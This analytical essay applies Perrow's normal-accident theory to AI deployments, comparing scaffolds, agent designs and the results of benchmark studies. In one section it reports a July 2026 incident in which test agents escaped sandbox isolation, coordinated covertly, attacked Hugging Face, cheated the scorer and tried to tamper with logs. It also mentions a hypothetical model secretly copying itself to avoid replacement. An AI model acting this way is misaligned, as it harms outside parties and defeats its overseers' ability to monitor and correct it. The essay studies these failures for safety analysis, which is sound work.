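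Companies have also begun to link agents to one another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a network of agents in which a miscommunication empties someone's bank account or merges two people's claims. Little data on real failures was available when it was written. *EAIR* (2026), on agents inside companies, looks for risk at the points where agents hand over work, approve it, record it or delegate it. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) hypothesizes that models can fail together even if each one behaves perfectly by itself. All three place an important part of the risk in the interactions between models.

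Bianchi and colleagues were therefore right to expect tighter coupling. But "Current AI" has become harder to draw as one point, because the older uses continue. A law firm that asks a model for a summary and reads it the next morning has as much slack as it would have had in 2023, while an agent that pays refunds without approval has very little.

Models do affect coupling indirectly. The freight company would not have dropped the clerk's approval if the model had often been wrong, so a more capable model can lead companies to remove the steps that give a process slack. An assessor who knows how capable a model is might reasonably predict that companies will build tightly coupled products with it. This is a prediction about companies' choices, and each company can still keep the clerk.

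### How much of the argument survives

The argument from opacity shows that a general-purpose model is probably complex inside, which bears on the interaction axis. An assessor might one day be able to rank two models by their internal complexity, as Perrow ranked two kinds of engine. For products that contain the model, the argument gives at most a lower bound on complexity, and only under certain conditions. If the model's output reaches other parts of the product in an open form, such as free text or commands, and nothing checks it effectively, the product has at least one source of interactions that nobody can trace in time. If the model can only answer yes or no to someone who looks at the evidence, the bound may be too low to matter. Kolt and colleagues, who make the strongest case that AI is complex, also accept that AI systems in closed or little-connected settings are likely to pose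 less severe risks.

Nobody has worked out how high the bound would be, and Sammarco's method can't supply a figure for a trained model.

The argument gives no value for coupling. Even where the lower bound applies, it rules out only the linear side of the chart, so the product could still be anywhere on the complex side, from the universities at the bottom to the nuclear plants at the top.

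## The argument that each deployment has its own position

A company can loosen a product's coupling by adding a confirmation screen, or tighten it by removing a clerk's approval, without changing the model's weights. The argument from coupling turns this observation into a general claim:

1. Coupling consists of the delay, slack and substitutes between parts.
2. A model's weights have no delay, slack or substitutes around them until someone connects them to something.
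3. Whoever deploys the model chooses those connections.
4. Therefore, coupling belongs to the deployment, and one model can have as many positions as it has deployments.

The first premise leaves out two items on Perrow's list, whether the steps have a fixed order and whether there is more than one way to reach the goal, but both also depend on how someone has arranged the parts.

On the second premise, a file of weights is like a valve in a warehouse, neither tightly nor loosely coupled to anything. The fixed steps of the model's calculation don't count against this, because they are the same in every product. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*, a 2026 essay by a cybersecurity practitioner, similarly argues that the security threats experts list for agents, such as the misuse of tools and the abuse of access rights, arise only when a model is part of an application with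 real permissions.

The third premise is more doubtful. A deployer chooses the tools and the approval steps, but not everything that lies beyond them.

### Slow organisations and fast networks

In *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, Maas (2018) gives reasons for tight coupling that are mostly about where people use AI, although he seems at first to reject the argument. He describes AI systems as tightly coupled and fast, arguably more so than nuclear reactors, and doubts that a person watching them could always step in before an error spreads. He has in mind systems connected to large networks, and systems that compete with others in financial trading, in cyberspace or on the battlefield. A trading program, for example, has little slack partly because a slower one would lose money to its rivals.

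Maas then makes an exception for uses in which the output is less closely tied to irreversible physical outcomes, such as software that helps courts decide on sentences. He considers bias in such software a pressing problem, but the human organisations that act on its output are slow, and some of the decisions are not urgent, so staff have time to notice errors or test the results for statistical discrepancies. He adds that this holds "for now". If a court began to act on the output automatically, the exception would no longer apply, even if nobody had changed the software.

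Maas judges coupling by how a system is used, which fits the argument from coupling, but he judges complexity largely by the algorithm, for reasons much like those in the argument from opacity. He was writing about narrow systems, each built for one job, so he had little reason to distinguish a model from its use. The distinction matters more for a general-purpose model, because a court and a trading firm could use the same weights.

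Delay helps only if somebody uses it to catch errors, and a judge could become as complacent as a clerk who stops reading the tracking records. Maas's example of such complacency is the Patriot air defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war. A slow court also gives little protection against a steady fault, such as software that is slightly unfair to every defendant, because the harm accumulates at the court's ordinary pace. Loose coupling makes a system accident less likely, but a component failure in the court can still do a great deal of damage.

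Maas also observes that AI is arguably easier to customise than a nuclear plant. A plant's operators can't postpone removing heat from the fuel, whereas a company can often make its software wait. He suggests that regulators and developers look for ways to reduce coupling or opacity, or to limit a system's speed and autonomy outside its intended environment. He leaves it to later research to identify the sectors and applications most prone to normal accidents, and where they could gain slack without performing worse.

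### One machine with several ratings

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, offer a scheme for rating applications in this way. The assessor first lists the AI's "targets", meaning the things that its output can affect. In a chemical plant, a target could be a valve, the flow of fluid through it, or the reaction further down the line. The assessor also records four things that determine whether a person could step in before an accident:

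- how long the output takes to affect the target
- how much of the system's state people can observe
- how often anyone looks
- how easily an operator could correct a problem

For each target, the assessor then rates the coupling and the complexity of the interactions, and reads the risk of a system accident from a grid adapted from Perrow's chart:

| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate | Complex interactions |
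|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium risk | High risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Medium | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| Low | Low risk | Low risk | Medium risk |

One of their examples is HAL 9000, the fictional computer that runs a spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They rate its coupling to life support as high, because pressures in different chambers can suddenly affect one another, and its coupling to navigation as low, because the crew plans manoeuvres long in advance. The interactions are moderately complex in both cases, so the grid gives a high risk for life support and a low one for navigation. They also give a robot vacuum cleaner two ratings, a medium risk for its movement around a home and a low one for the cleanliness of the floor, which gets dirty slowly if neglected.

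If the same program on the same ship can have both high and low coupling, then coupling isn't a property of the program. But HAL also weakens the claim that each deployment has one position, because it is a single deployment with several ratings. Williams and Yampolskiy don't combine the ratings into one. An assessor could use the worst rating or treat each target as a separate subsystem, but "one position per deployment" is a simplification either way.

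Another part of the scheme rates the AI itself, regardless of the system around it, on autonomy, complexity of goals, potential to escape confinement, and resemblance to a person. None of these four scales corresponds to coupling or to complex interactions. But the autonomy rating can still depend on the surrounding system. Williams and Yampolskiy put GPT-2, an early language model, at level 1, and reserve level 2 for agents that have goals and interact repeatedly with an environment. A scaffold that lets a language model act, receive the result and act again supplies much of what level 2 requires.

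The scheme has had little testing. Williams and Yampolskiy applied it to three cases, one of them fictional, and did not check whether other assessors would give the same ratings. Their definition of coupling is also broader than slack, since it includes the number and strength of connections, and they rate delay separately.

The vacuum cleaner example shows how much a rating depends on the surroundings the assessor imagines. Williams and Yampolskiy estimated that the most damage it could do was a few hundred dollars. They later added a footnote about a similar robot that became tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free. They had considered furniture, stairs and water, but not a person lying in the robot's path.

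### Four deployments of the same model

Suppose four organisations use identical weights. A law firm has a drafting assistant, and a solicitor reads each letter before sending it. A travel company has a coding agent that can edit its booking website and release the changes without approval. The freight company has its refund agent, which pays up to 50 dollars without asking a clerk. A research company runs 300 agents that collect data from the internet, write programs to analyse it, and pass work to one another through shared files.

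The table rates each deployment on seven of Perrow's properties. The ratings are the author's own illustration and do not come from a study.

| Property | Drafting assistant | Coding agent | Refund agent | 300 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-mode connections | Linear: each letter is a separate job | Complex: searches, bookings and payments share some code | In between: the payment and the reorder rely on one tracking record | Complex: many agents rely on the same files |
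| Feedback loops | Linear: one letter does not affect the next | Complex: each change alters the error reports that guide later changes | Linear: one refund does not affect the next | Complex: agents respond to one another's results |
| Information | Linear: the solicitor reads the letter itself | Complex: engineers see error counts, not each customer's screen | Complex: the agent has a tracking record, not the parcel | Complex: supervisors can read only summaries |
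| Delay | Loose: a letter can wait | Tight: a faulty change reaches customers at once | Undecided: the agent does not wait, but the payment might | Tight: agents act on new files within seconds |
| Order of steps | Loose: the firm can draft letters in any order | Tight: testing has to come before release | Tight: the agent checks, pays, reorders and apologises in turn | Loose: agents can divide the work in many ways |
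| Slack | Loose: a bad draft costs a few minutes | Tight: customers are using the only live copy | In between: the 50-dollar limit keeps each mistake small | Tight: nobody has time to follow every agent |
| Substitutes | Loose: the solicitor can write the letter | In between: engineers can restore the old code, but perhaps not lost bookings | In between: clerks can take over if enough of them remain | Tight: no team of people could work as fast |
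| **Position** | **Linear and loose** | **Complex and tight** | **Mostly linear, coupling undecided** | **Complex and fairly tight** |

The table leaves out limited understanding, because the mechanism inside the model is equally obscure in all four cases.

The coding agent could have a system accident. Suppose it renames a field in the booking database. Its tests pass because they run on an old copy of the data. The program that counts failed bookings still checks the old field, finds nothing, and reports no errors. The agent treats the report as a success and releases its next change, while customers lose their bookings. Either fault would be minor without the other, because up-to-date test data would have exposed the renamed field and a working error count would have alerted the engineers. Together they hide the problem, much as the indicator light at Three Mile Island hid the open valve.

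In the law firm, the same model might put the wrong date in a letter, which is a component failure. Whether or not the solicitor catches it, anyone who later compares the letter with the file can see what went wrong.

If these ratings are roughly right, the same model weights can be used in one product that belongs in the post office's cell and another that belongs in the nuclear plant's. Many of the ratings are open to dispute. For example, if the travel company can restore both its code and its bookings within a minute, the coding agent's coupling is much looser than the table indicates. But that dispute is about the company's backups, so examining the weights couldn't settle it.

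The research company could also change its deployment's position on the chart by cutting off the agents' internet access and having a person read their results before anyone uses them. This would loosen the coupling while leaving the interactions complex, moving the deployment towards universities.

Making the interactions more linear is harder. When the risk of a system accident is medium or higher, Williams and Yampolskiy recommend reducing the complexity around the AI and adding central control. But they also write that centralisation tightens coupling while reducing complexity. One agent that assigned all the work would make the other 299 easier to follow, but its mistakes would reach all of them.

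Perrow described this as a dilemma for human organisations. According to *Accidents, Normal*, tight coupling calls for central decisions, because only people at the top can see the state of the whole system, but complex interactions call for local ones, because only the operators closest to an unexpected failure can make sense of it. He saw no clear way to have both, short of a massive and inefficient redesign.

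### The same refund agent at two companies

The table leaves the refund agent's coupling undecided because it depends on how the company pays out refunds. Suppose a second freight company installs an agent with the same weights, instructions, tools and 50-dollar limit. The first company puts refunds in a file that its bank processes at midnight, while the second uses a payment service that moves the money within seconds.

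At two in the afternoon, a faulty update makes the scanners at both companies' warehouses mark late parcels as lost. Each agent starts to pay 200 unjustified refunds an hour, averaging 40 dollars each. At five o'clock, an accounts clerk at each company notices that the day's total is far too high and stops the agent.

The first clerk deletes the 600 unjustified refunds from the file. The company has to write some embarrassing emails, but the money is still in its account. At the second company, $24,000 has already gone to customers, and the clerk can only ask them to send it back.

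The difference comes down to three lengths of time. Let *h* be how long the scaffold holds a refund before passing it on, *s* how long the payment system then takes to make it final, and *d* how long the mistake continues before someone notices and acts. The company can stop every unjustified refund if

*h* + *s* > *d*.

At both companies *h* is zero and *d* is three hours. For the first unjustified refund, *s* is ten hours at the first company and a few seconds at the second. The agent's configuration determines only *h*, so two deployments with the same configuration can differ in coupling.

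AHRQ PSNet describes a process as tightly coupled if, once started, it must finish within a certain time. Both refunds have such a deadline, since even the slower one becomes final at midnight. The important comparison is between the deadline and the time people need to notice and correct a mistake.

The second company could make up for its fast payments by setting *h* to four hours. The first unjustified refund would then be due to go out at six o'clock, an hour after the clerk stopped it. So a deployer can add slack, though customers would wait longer for their money. But nobody can tell from the deployment alone how much slack it already has.

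Even ten hours would be useless if nobody could see the total, if the clerk checked it only once a week, or if she had no power to delete a payment. Each of these problems corresponds to one of the other three conditions for stepping in that Williams and Yampolskiy list, and here all three conditions depend on the company using the agent.

A defender of this argument could reply that the payment service is one of the agent's tools, so the two deployments were never identical. That is a reasonable way to draw the boundary, but it means a deployment can move on the chart when the people who run the agent have changed nothing. For example, the first company's bank might switch from midnight processing to instant payment and tell only the accounts department, so the people who run the agent might not know. If the boundary includes the bank, the deployer does not choose all the connections and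 the third premise is false, but if it leaves out the bank, the deployment does not determine the coupling. In both cases, the conclusion that coupling belongs to the deployment is too strong.

The same problem arises with the drafting assistant. Its deployment prevents it from sending letters, but the solicitor who reads them is part of the integrated system. If a firm's solicitors signed letters without reading them, the coupling would be tighter even though the deployment was identical.

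Working practices can also change after the deployer has made its choices. Williams and Yampolskiy describe "practical drift", a term from Scott Snook's research on a friendly fire accident, where staff gradually depart from written procedures to work more efficiently. They say drift loosens a system designed to be tightly coupled, which becomes dangerous when an emergency or special mission suddenly requires close coordination that staff no longer practise. With AI, drift could also tighten the coupling, because each solicitor who stops reading letters removes a delay that the firm's procedures still rely on.

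Once the system being analysed extends beyond the deployment, it is hard to decide where it ends. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay that borrows its title from a book by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a property of systems and advises analysts to "think up the chain". The chain runs from the deployment and its monitoring to the company's management, and then to regulators, courts and public debate. The essay says that choosing which systems to include takes judgement.

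For coupling, an assessor may be able to draw a narrower boundary that includes only what can still delay or stop the harm once a failure has begun. For an unjustified refund, that includes the clerk and the bank but not the courts, because a lawsuit would start long after the money was gone. A court could still affect the company's later choices, and so the position of the next system it builds.

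### Whether safety is a property of the model

A better-known debate is about whether a model can be safe independently of its use. In March 2024, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by looking at a model alone. They gave the example of phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to get them to open a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary request to read a document before a deadline. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the criminal never shows to the model. A developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as filters that scan incoming mail. Their exceptions are a few kinds of content, including sexual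 images of children, that are harmful however they are used.

Their essay is mainly about misuse. They think the argument also applies to accidents, though less strongly, and they leave the full analysis to others. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) covers accidents and draws seven lessons from system safety, a field that has studied harm in software-controlled systems for decades.

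The limited scope matters for Perrow's chart because a system accident, by definition, happens to people who are trying to be safe. Accidents also make up much of the record of AI failures. In 2021, Williams and Yampolskiy found some malicious intent in only eight of the 92 cases then in a public database of AI incidents. General-purpose models were not yet in wide use, and the database covered only what people chose to report, so the proportion may be very different now.

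The argument from coupling applies to accidents even when the model has all the relevant information, because it depends on the lack of delay between an action and its consequences. The argument about misuse is probably weaker for accidents, since it depends on the model lacking information. A criminal hides the purpose of a phishing email, whereas the freight company wants its refund agent to work well and can tell the model anything relevant. Its instructions could explain that payments become final within seconds, and the model might then be more careful with doubtful claims. If it still approved an unjustified refund, the money would be lost just as quickly.

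Cullen O'Keefe replied that May, in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), that it sometimes makes sense to apply safety measures to the model itself. He thought that other measures belong in the system or the deployment context, and that blanket statements excluding either kind are unhelpful. His claim is narrower than his title because it is about where people should act, not where the risk comes from. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that aligning models and testing them for harmful behaviour are not useless, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

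*Position* (2026), a paper on limiting what models can do, also recommends combining three kinds of measures, because each has its own ways of failing when used alone. They are controls on the training data, changes to the weights or internal representations, and guardrails on a finished system's inputs, outputs and actions. The first two carry over to every deployment of the same weights, but guardrails are part of the scaffold and can differ between deployments.

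Applied to accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that a model has no position on the chart until someone specifies a use. O'Keefe's reply does not give it one, because a measure can be the same in every copy of a model and still affect coupling differently in each deployment. Suppose a developer trains the model to ask for permission before making any payment that it can't reverse. At one freight company, a clerk checks the tracking record before approving a refund. At another, an engineer has set the scaffold to approve every request automatically, so refunds go out as fast as they did before the training, even though both companies use the same weights.

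## Whether the deployer's design fixes the position

An assessor who places each deployment separately assumes first that the scaffold affects how the model behaves, so that findings about the model in one product may not hold in the next, and second that the deployer decides what the model can reach. Researchers have tested the first assumption in several experiments. The second was tested outside an experiment in July 2026, when a large group of supposedly isolated agents at OpenAI worked together to break into another company's systems.

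### Four ways of asking the same questions

In the largest of these experiments, Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave six leading models questions from four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The benchmarks covered social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe), and whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Each model answered the questions directly and then through three scaffolds:

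- ReAct lets the model reason in steps and use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search before it answers.
- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the answer, which the first copy may then revise once.
- Map-reduce makes the model split the question into smaller ones, answer each in a separate call, and combine the results.

Gringras registered his hypotheses in advance and analysed 60,112 scored evaluations. On average, the scaffold made little difference. The models gave a safe answer 75.9 per cent of the time when asked directly, 75.1 per cent with ReAct, 75.0 per cent with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6 per cent with map-reduce. The type of scaffold explained 0.5 per cent of the variation, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1 per cent. An assessor who saw only these figures might ignore the scaffold unless it was map-reduce.

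But the averages conceal large changes in individual models. On the sycophancy questions, the models resisted the user's opinion this often:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
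| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

The sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro, is missing because a different version of Gemini had answered these questions by mistake.

Under map-reduce, Opus got much worse and Llama got much better, and their changes on the same questions differed by 35.6 points. This narrowed the gap between the two models from 38 points when they were asked directly to only 2.4 points. A company that asked the questions directly would have had a strong reason to prefer Opus, but that reason would have almost disappeared if it used map-reduce. Some narrowing is to be expected, since Llama started at 11 per cent and had far more room to rise than to fall. Even so, the direct scores were a very poor guide to how the two models compared in the scaffold.

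### What the scaffold changed

Part of the map-reduce effect seems to come from information lost between steps. Most of the questions were multiple choice, but the calls that answered the smaller questions usually did not receive the answer options. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found signs of answer options in half of the inputs to the splitting step. He found them in none of the first calls that followed, three of the second and five of the third. The last step received the whole question again, but it had to combine answers that the model had written without the options.

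He then put the options back into every call for 200 of the questions on bias and misconceptions. This recovered 91 per cent of what Opus had lost and 40 per cent of what GPT-5.2 had lost, but none of Llama's smaller loss. The missing options therefore explain some of the drop, but how much varies by model.

The format of a question also affects the score when nothing else in the scaffold changes. In a separate test on matched questions, five models resisted sycophancy 33.7 per cent of the time when they chose from options and 53.3 per cent when they wrote their own answers. Software scored the multiple-choice answers and another AI model judged the written ones, so some of this gap may come from the scoring. Gringras therefore does not treat the lower map-reduce scores as proof that the models became less safe.

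Gringras also looked for why Opus and Llama moved in opposite directions. The sycophancy questions begin with a user's self-description, and the models sometimes copied details from it, such as the user's politics, into the smaller questions. Opus did so for half of the questions. It resisted the user's opinion in 18.7 per cent of those cases and in 46.0 per cent of the others. Llama showed a similar difference but copied such details only half as often. This is a plausible explanation, but he found the pattern after seeing the results, and the questions that led a model to copy these details may have been harder to begin with.

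The wording of an instruction can matter more than the number of steps. In another experiment with 300 questions about bias, Gringras kept the same four calls and changed only how strictly the model had to review its work, so an engineer's diagram of the scaffold would look the same for every version. A light review changed accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. A strict review for bias lowered accuracy in all six models, with losses ranging from 2.3 points for Opus to 22 points for Mistral Large 2. Most of the loss was on questions whose answers were in the text, where the models more often replied that they could not tell.

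These simple scaffolds had no access to the internet or anything else outside the question. Gringras also tried three commercial frameworks, but with only 50 questions per set-up. He built his testing software largely with Opus, one of the models tested. When he left Opus out, the average drop under map-reduce shrank from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remained clear.

Gringras estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1. The uncertainty range ran from 0 to 0.879, so such a score could be anything from useless to very good. He concludes that nobody should decide whether to deploy a model based on such a score. This also counts against giving a model one safety rating for all its uses, though even a reliable rating would not be a position on Perrow's chart.

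### One scaffold and several models

A smaller experiment suggests that an assessor could not rate the scaffold alone and ignore which model was inside it either. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) compared four scaffolds that consisted only of different instructions to the model. One produced a plain chatbot. The other three told the model to ask about missing details, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to state its confidence and suggest ways to check the answer.

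They tried the four sets of instructions on three models with 15 medical, legal and technical prompts, which gave 180 transcripts. Two raters, who did not know which instructions the model had received, scored each transcript from 0 to 2 on how well it helped the user check the answer. The checking instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score from 0.42 to 2, the maximum. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 under all four sets. Llama 4 Scout responded weakly to the instructions and scored highest as a plain chatbot.

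GPT-4o's flat score is puzzling. To illustrate the four scaffolds, Vishwarupe and colleagues print a conversation in which GPT-4o follows the checking instructions by giving its confidence, listing its assumptions, and naming a blood test that would settle the matter. The conversation was not part of the experiment, but it suggests that GPT-4o can follow such instructions at least sometimes. With only 60 transcripts for each model, the flat score may reflect these prompts as much as it reflects GPT-4o.

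They summarise their view as a formula, *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), where *B* is the behaviour of the deployed system, *M* the model's weights, *S* the scaffold and *C* the context, including the users and the people who oversee the system. Knowing only *M* or only *S* isn't enough to work out *B*. If the freight company keeps its refund software but replaces the model with a newer one, its old test results may no longer hold.

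Vishwarupe and colleagues also write that evidence about a model gives only an upper bound for claims about a deployment. If they mean that a deployment can't behave better than the model does alone, their own results contradict them, because Opus 4.7 was far more helpful with the checking instructions than without them. Gringras also found that a scaffold can improve behaviour, with Llama 4 resisting sycophancy nearly three times as often under map-reduce.

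### From answering questions to acting

All these experiments judged what models wrote, but an agent also acts. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that a model's answers are a poor guide to what an agent built on it will do. Many safety tests describe a situation to the model and ask how it would behave. A tester who uses the answer as evidence about agents has to assume that it carries over to every relevant scaffold and every relevant real situation.

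They give four reasons to doubt that it carries over to other scaffolds. An agent receives different inputs, has many more possible actions, keeps responding to the results of its actions, and works with memory and planning steps that the scaffold provides. In one of their examples, a questionnaire tells a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in the same situation would have to notice the plan in an email about a new release, among chat messages about lunch and a document on fire safety, and nothing would present copying itself as one of two options.

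Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite other researchers' experiments. In several, models that refused a harmful request in conversation often carried it out when run as agents. In another, standard safety training made a badly behaved model act well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. Scaffolds can have an even larger effect on skill. One simple scaffold raised a model's success rate at a number puzzle from about 7 per cent to as much as 74 per cent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young add that if scaffolds did not change what models do, developers would have little reason to build them.

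ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold in Gringras's study left most of the four differences unchanged, so their small average effects may not conflict with this. The models answered the same questions with or without the scaffolds, and could not act on anything outside the test. Much of the evidence about agents concerns skill or deliberate misuse, so it is less informative about how an agent behaves when an ordinary user gives it an ordinary task. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary and the question open.

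### No measure of complexity or coupling

None of these studies measures complexity or coupling. Gringras counted safe answers, Vishwarupe and colleagues rated conversations, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young reviewed research on behaviour and skill. Nobody acts on the answers in a benchmark, so a mistake cannot spread and there is no slack to use up. A model that agrees too readily with its users may give bad advice, but this does not make the product around it more tightly coupled.

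The studies are indirectly relevant to the interaction axis. Perrow counts limited understanding as one mark of complexity, and nobody seems able to predict how a new combination of model and scaffold will behave from tests of either one alone. An assessor therefore has some reason to judge an untested deployment more complex than a tested one with similar parts.

The two freight companies' refund agents behaved identically but differed in coupling, so the argument from coupling does not depend on these experiments.

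Testing complexity and coupling directly would require a different kind of experiment. A researcher could build several deployments around the same weights and introduce the same small fault into each, such as a batch of mislabelled parcels. The researcher would then record how far and how quickly the trouble spread, and how long the staff took to work out what was happening.

### The Hugging Face incident

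In the experiments, the researchers decided what each model could reach, and the models stayed within those limits. This was not the case at OpenAI in July 2026. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what happened.

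OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had its own sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the program inside it from affecting anything outside. According to METR, the agents nevertheless exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

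Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood Research investigator, published a summary under the same title. Within four hours, the agents had developed a way to cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheating, sometimes by trying to tamper with the logs. METR judged that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly meant to find out how the scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

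By OpenAI's account, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The agents had been working together for days, so there was time to stop them, but no one at OpenAI could use that time without knowing what the agents were doing.

### Two readings of the incident

On one reading, the model's capability moved the system away from the position its designers had chosen. OpenAI had set up separate agents with separate tasks, but the agents formed a network themselves. A much weaker model in the same sandboxes would probably have failed the test without reaching the other agents or anyone else. If so, the weights affect a system's position, and an assessor who looks only at what the deployer connected will miss an important factor.

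On the other reading, the containment was at fault. The agents could use only connections that the sandboxes left open, so those connections were part of the integrated system from the start, even if no diagram showed them. If the sandboxes had held, the same model would have stayed inside. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* also had a path between its cargo and its engine room that was not on the blueprints, and people would attribute the explosion to that path rather than to any ability of the oil to find it.

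Both claims about what would have happened otherwise are plausible, and they are compatible because an escape requires both a gap and something that can get through it. A two-metre wall contains sheep but not cats. Similarly, whether a sandbox isolates an agent depends on both the sandbox and the agent.

The comparison with oil is also limited because a capable agent, unlike oil, which leaks through whatever crack it meets, can try one route after another and tell other agents what worked. A gap that would have stayed harmless for years with an older model may become a working connection within hours. An assessor therefore can't assume that a judgement about the containment will hold for the next model.

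The containment reading is also rather too easy to apply in hindsight. After any escape, an investigator can say the containment was faulty, because otherwise nothing would have escaped. Before an escape, the same claim helps only if someone can find the fault. With the capability reading, an assessor at least knows what to test in advance, which is how good a model is at finding and using connections that nobody meant it to have.

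But a high score on such a test would not give the model a position, because the same weights in a drafting assistant with no tools would have nothing to search and no other systems to reach. An assessor could use the score to judge how much to trust the deployer's diagram, but the position would still depend on what the model could reach. The containment reading is therefore better at placing the position, which belongs to the integrated system, including its faults, though the capability reading better explains why the designers misjudged it.

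More evidence could shift this balance. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active in incidents like this one, whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Evidence that a known gap had been left open would strengthen the containment reading, while evidence that training had rewarded agents for getting round obstacles would suggest that the weights explain more of what happened.

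The answers would also help decide whether this was a system accident in Perrow's sense. The isolation failed, the scoring program was open to cheating, and OpenAI did not notice the attack for days. This combination fits his definition if nobody had anticipated it. But OpenAI was testing how well agents could hack, and a sandbox exists to stop attempts to get out, so an investigator could reasonably call the sandbox's failure a component failure with serious consequences. Perrow's theory also has no obvious place for a component that works against the safeguards around it. He excluded accidents in which people did not try hard to be safe, but he was thinking of managers and operators, not machinery.

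### Intended and actual position

A deployment can therefore have two positions on the chart. Its intended position is the one an assessor would give it after reading the design, including the list of tools, the permissions and the procedures. Its actual position depends on how the parts affect one another once the system is running. On several of Perrow's properties, the two were far apart in July 2026:

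| Property | Intended | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Subsystems | About 1,200 separate sandboxes | Agents in contact with one another |
| Common-mode connections | One scoring method for all the agents | The scoring method and a shared message board |
| Feedback loops | One agent's work does not affect another's | Agents build on one another's results for days |
| Information | Logs record what each agent did | Agents try to alter the logs |

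The intended design already had a common-mode connection, because a single way of cheating worked throughout the test. Otherwise the design was close to the linear end of Perrow's chart, but the actual system was much more complex.

The change in coupling is less clear. By Perrow's criteria, much of the actual system was loosely coupled, since the agents could do their work in many different orders and no step had to follow another immediately. But one agent's discovery could now reach hundreds of others, and the attack had ended a week before OpenAI identified its source. The coupling was tight if an assessor compares the time before harm becomes final with the time people need to notice and act, as with the freight companies' refunds.

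The map-reduce scaffold is a milder case of the same mismatch. A designer might have assumed that the answer options would travel with the question, but they rarely reached the calls that needed them. Here a connection was missing, whereas at OpenAI there was one that the designers had meant to exclude. Gringras recommends that auditors check which safety instructions actually reach each part of a system. By the same reasoning, an auditor would try to pass something between two sandboxes before accepting that they are isolated.

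A single incident can't establish how often the two positions differ. The agents in this one had strong hacking skills, their task called for those skills, and the attempts to cheat went on for days. The law firm's drafting assistant has no tools, so its actual position probably differs from its intended one only when the solicitors stop reading the letters. The risk is greater for the travel company's coding agent, which can edit the software it runs beside. If that software includes the rule that limits the agent's releases, the agent could accidentally remove the rule while tidying the code.

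Deployers can narrow the difference by enforcing limits in places the agent can't reach. If the freight company writes its 50-dollar limit into the agent's instructions, the limit holds only as long as the model follows them. The limit holds whatever the model does if the bank refuses any larger payment from the agent's account, and an assessor can confirm this by attempting a payment of 51 dollars.

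## When many deployments share one model

Suppose a thousand companies run refund agents, and an assessor finds that each agent fails on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, about one agent fails per day on average, and the chance of ten or more failing on the same day is roughly one in ten million. If every failure comes from a fault in a model they all use, nothing may happen for almost three years, and then all thousand fail on the same day. Each agent's failure rate is the same in both cases, so rating the agents separately would not reveal the difference.

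The difference matters because some of the slack a company relies on is outside the company. When one refund agent fails, its owner can hire temporary clerks and ask the bank to chase a few hundred payments. When a thousand fail at once, there are not enough clerks, and the banks are busy with everyone else's payments. A model that serves many deployments is a common-mode connection in Perrow's sense, but unlike a heat exchanger in a chemical plant, it links organisations that may not know they share anything.

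Safety engineers distinguish two ways this can go wrong. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, define common mode failures as systems failing in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they use the same software design. In a common cause failure, one problem, such as a flood, leads to several failures that may look different. A shared model could produce either. A tendency to misread a certain date format would cause the same error in every deployment, while a power cut at the supplier's data centre would leave a law firm without one draft and a freight company without its whole refund desk.

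A shared fault doesn't have to show up everywhere at once. If the model misreads an unusual date format, each company has trouble only when a document in that format arrives, which might be in March for one and October for another. For companies to fail simultaneously, they also need a shared trigger, such as an update, an outage or a news event that everyone's customers ask about. A thousand companies failing on the same day is therefore the worst case.

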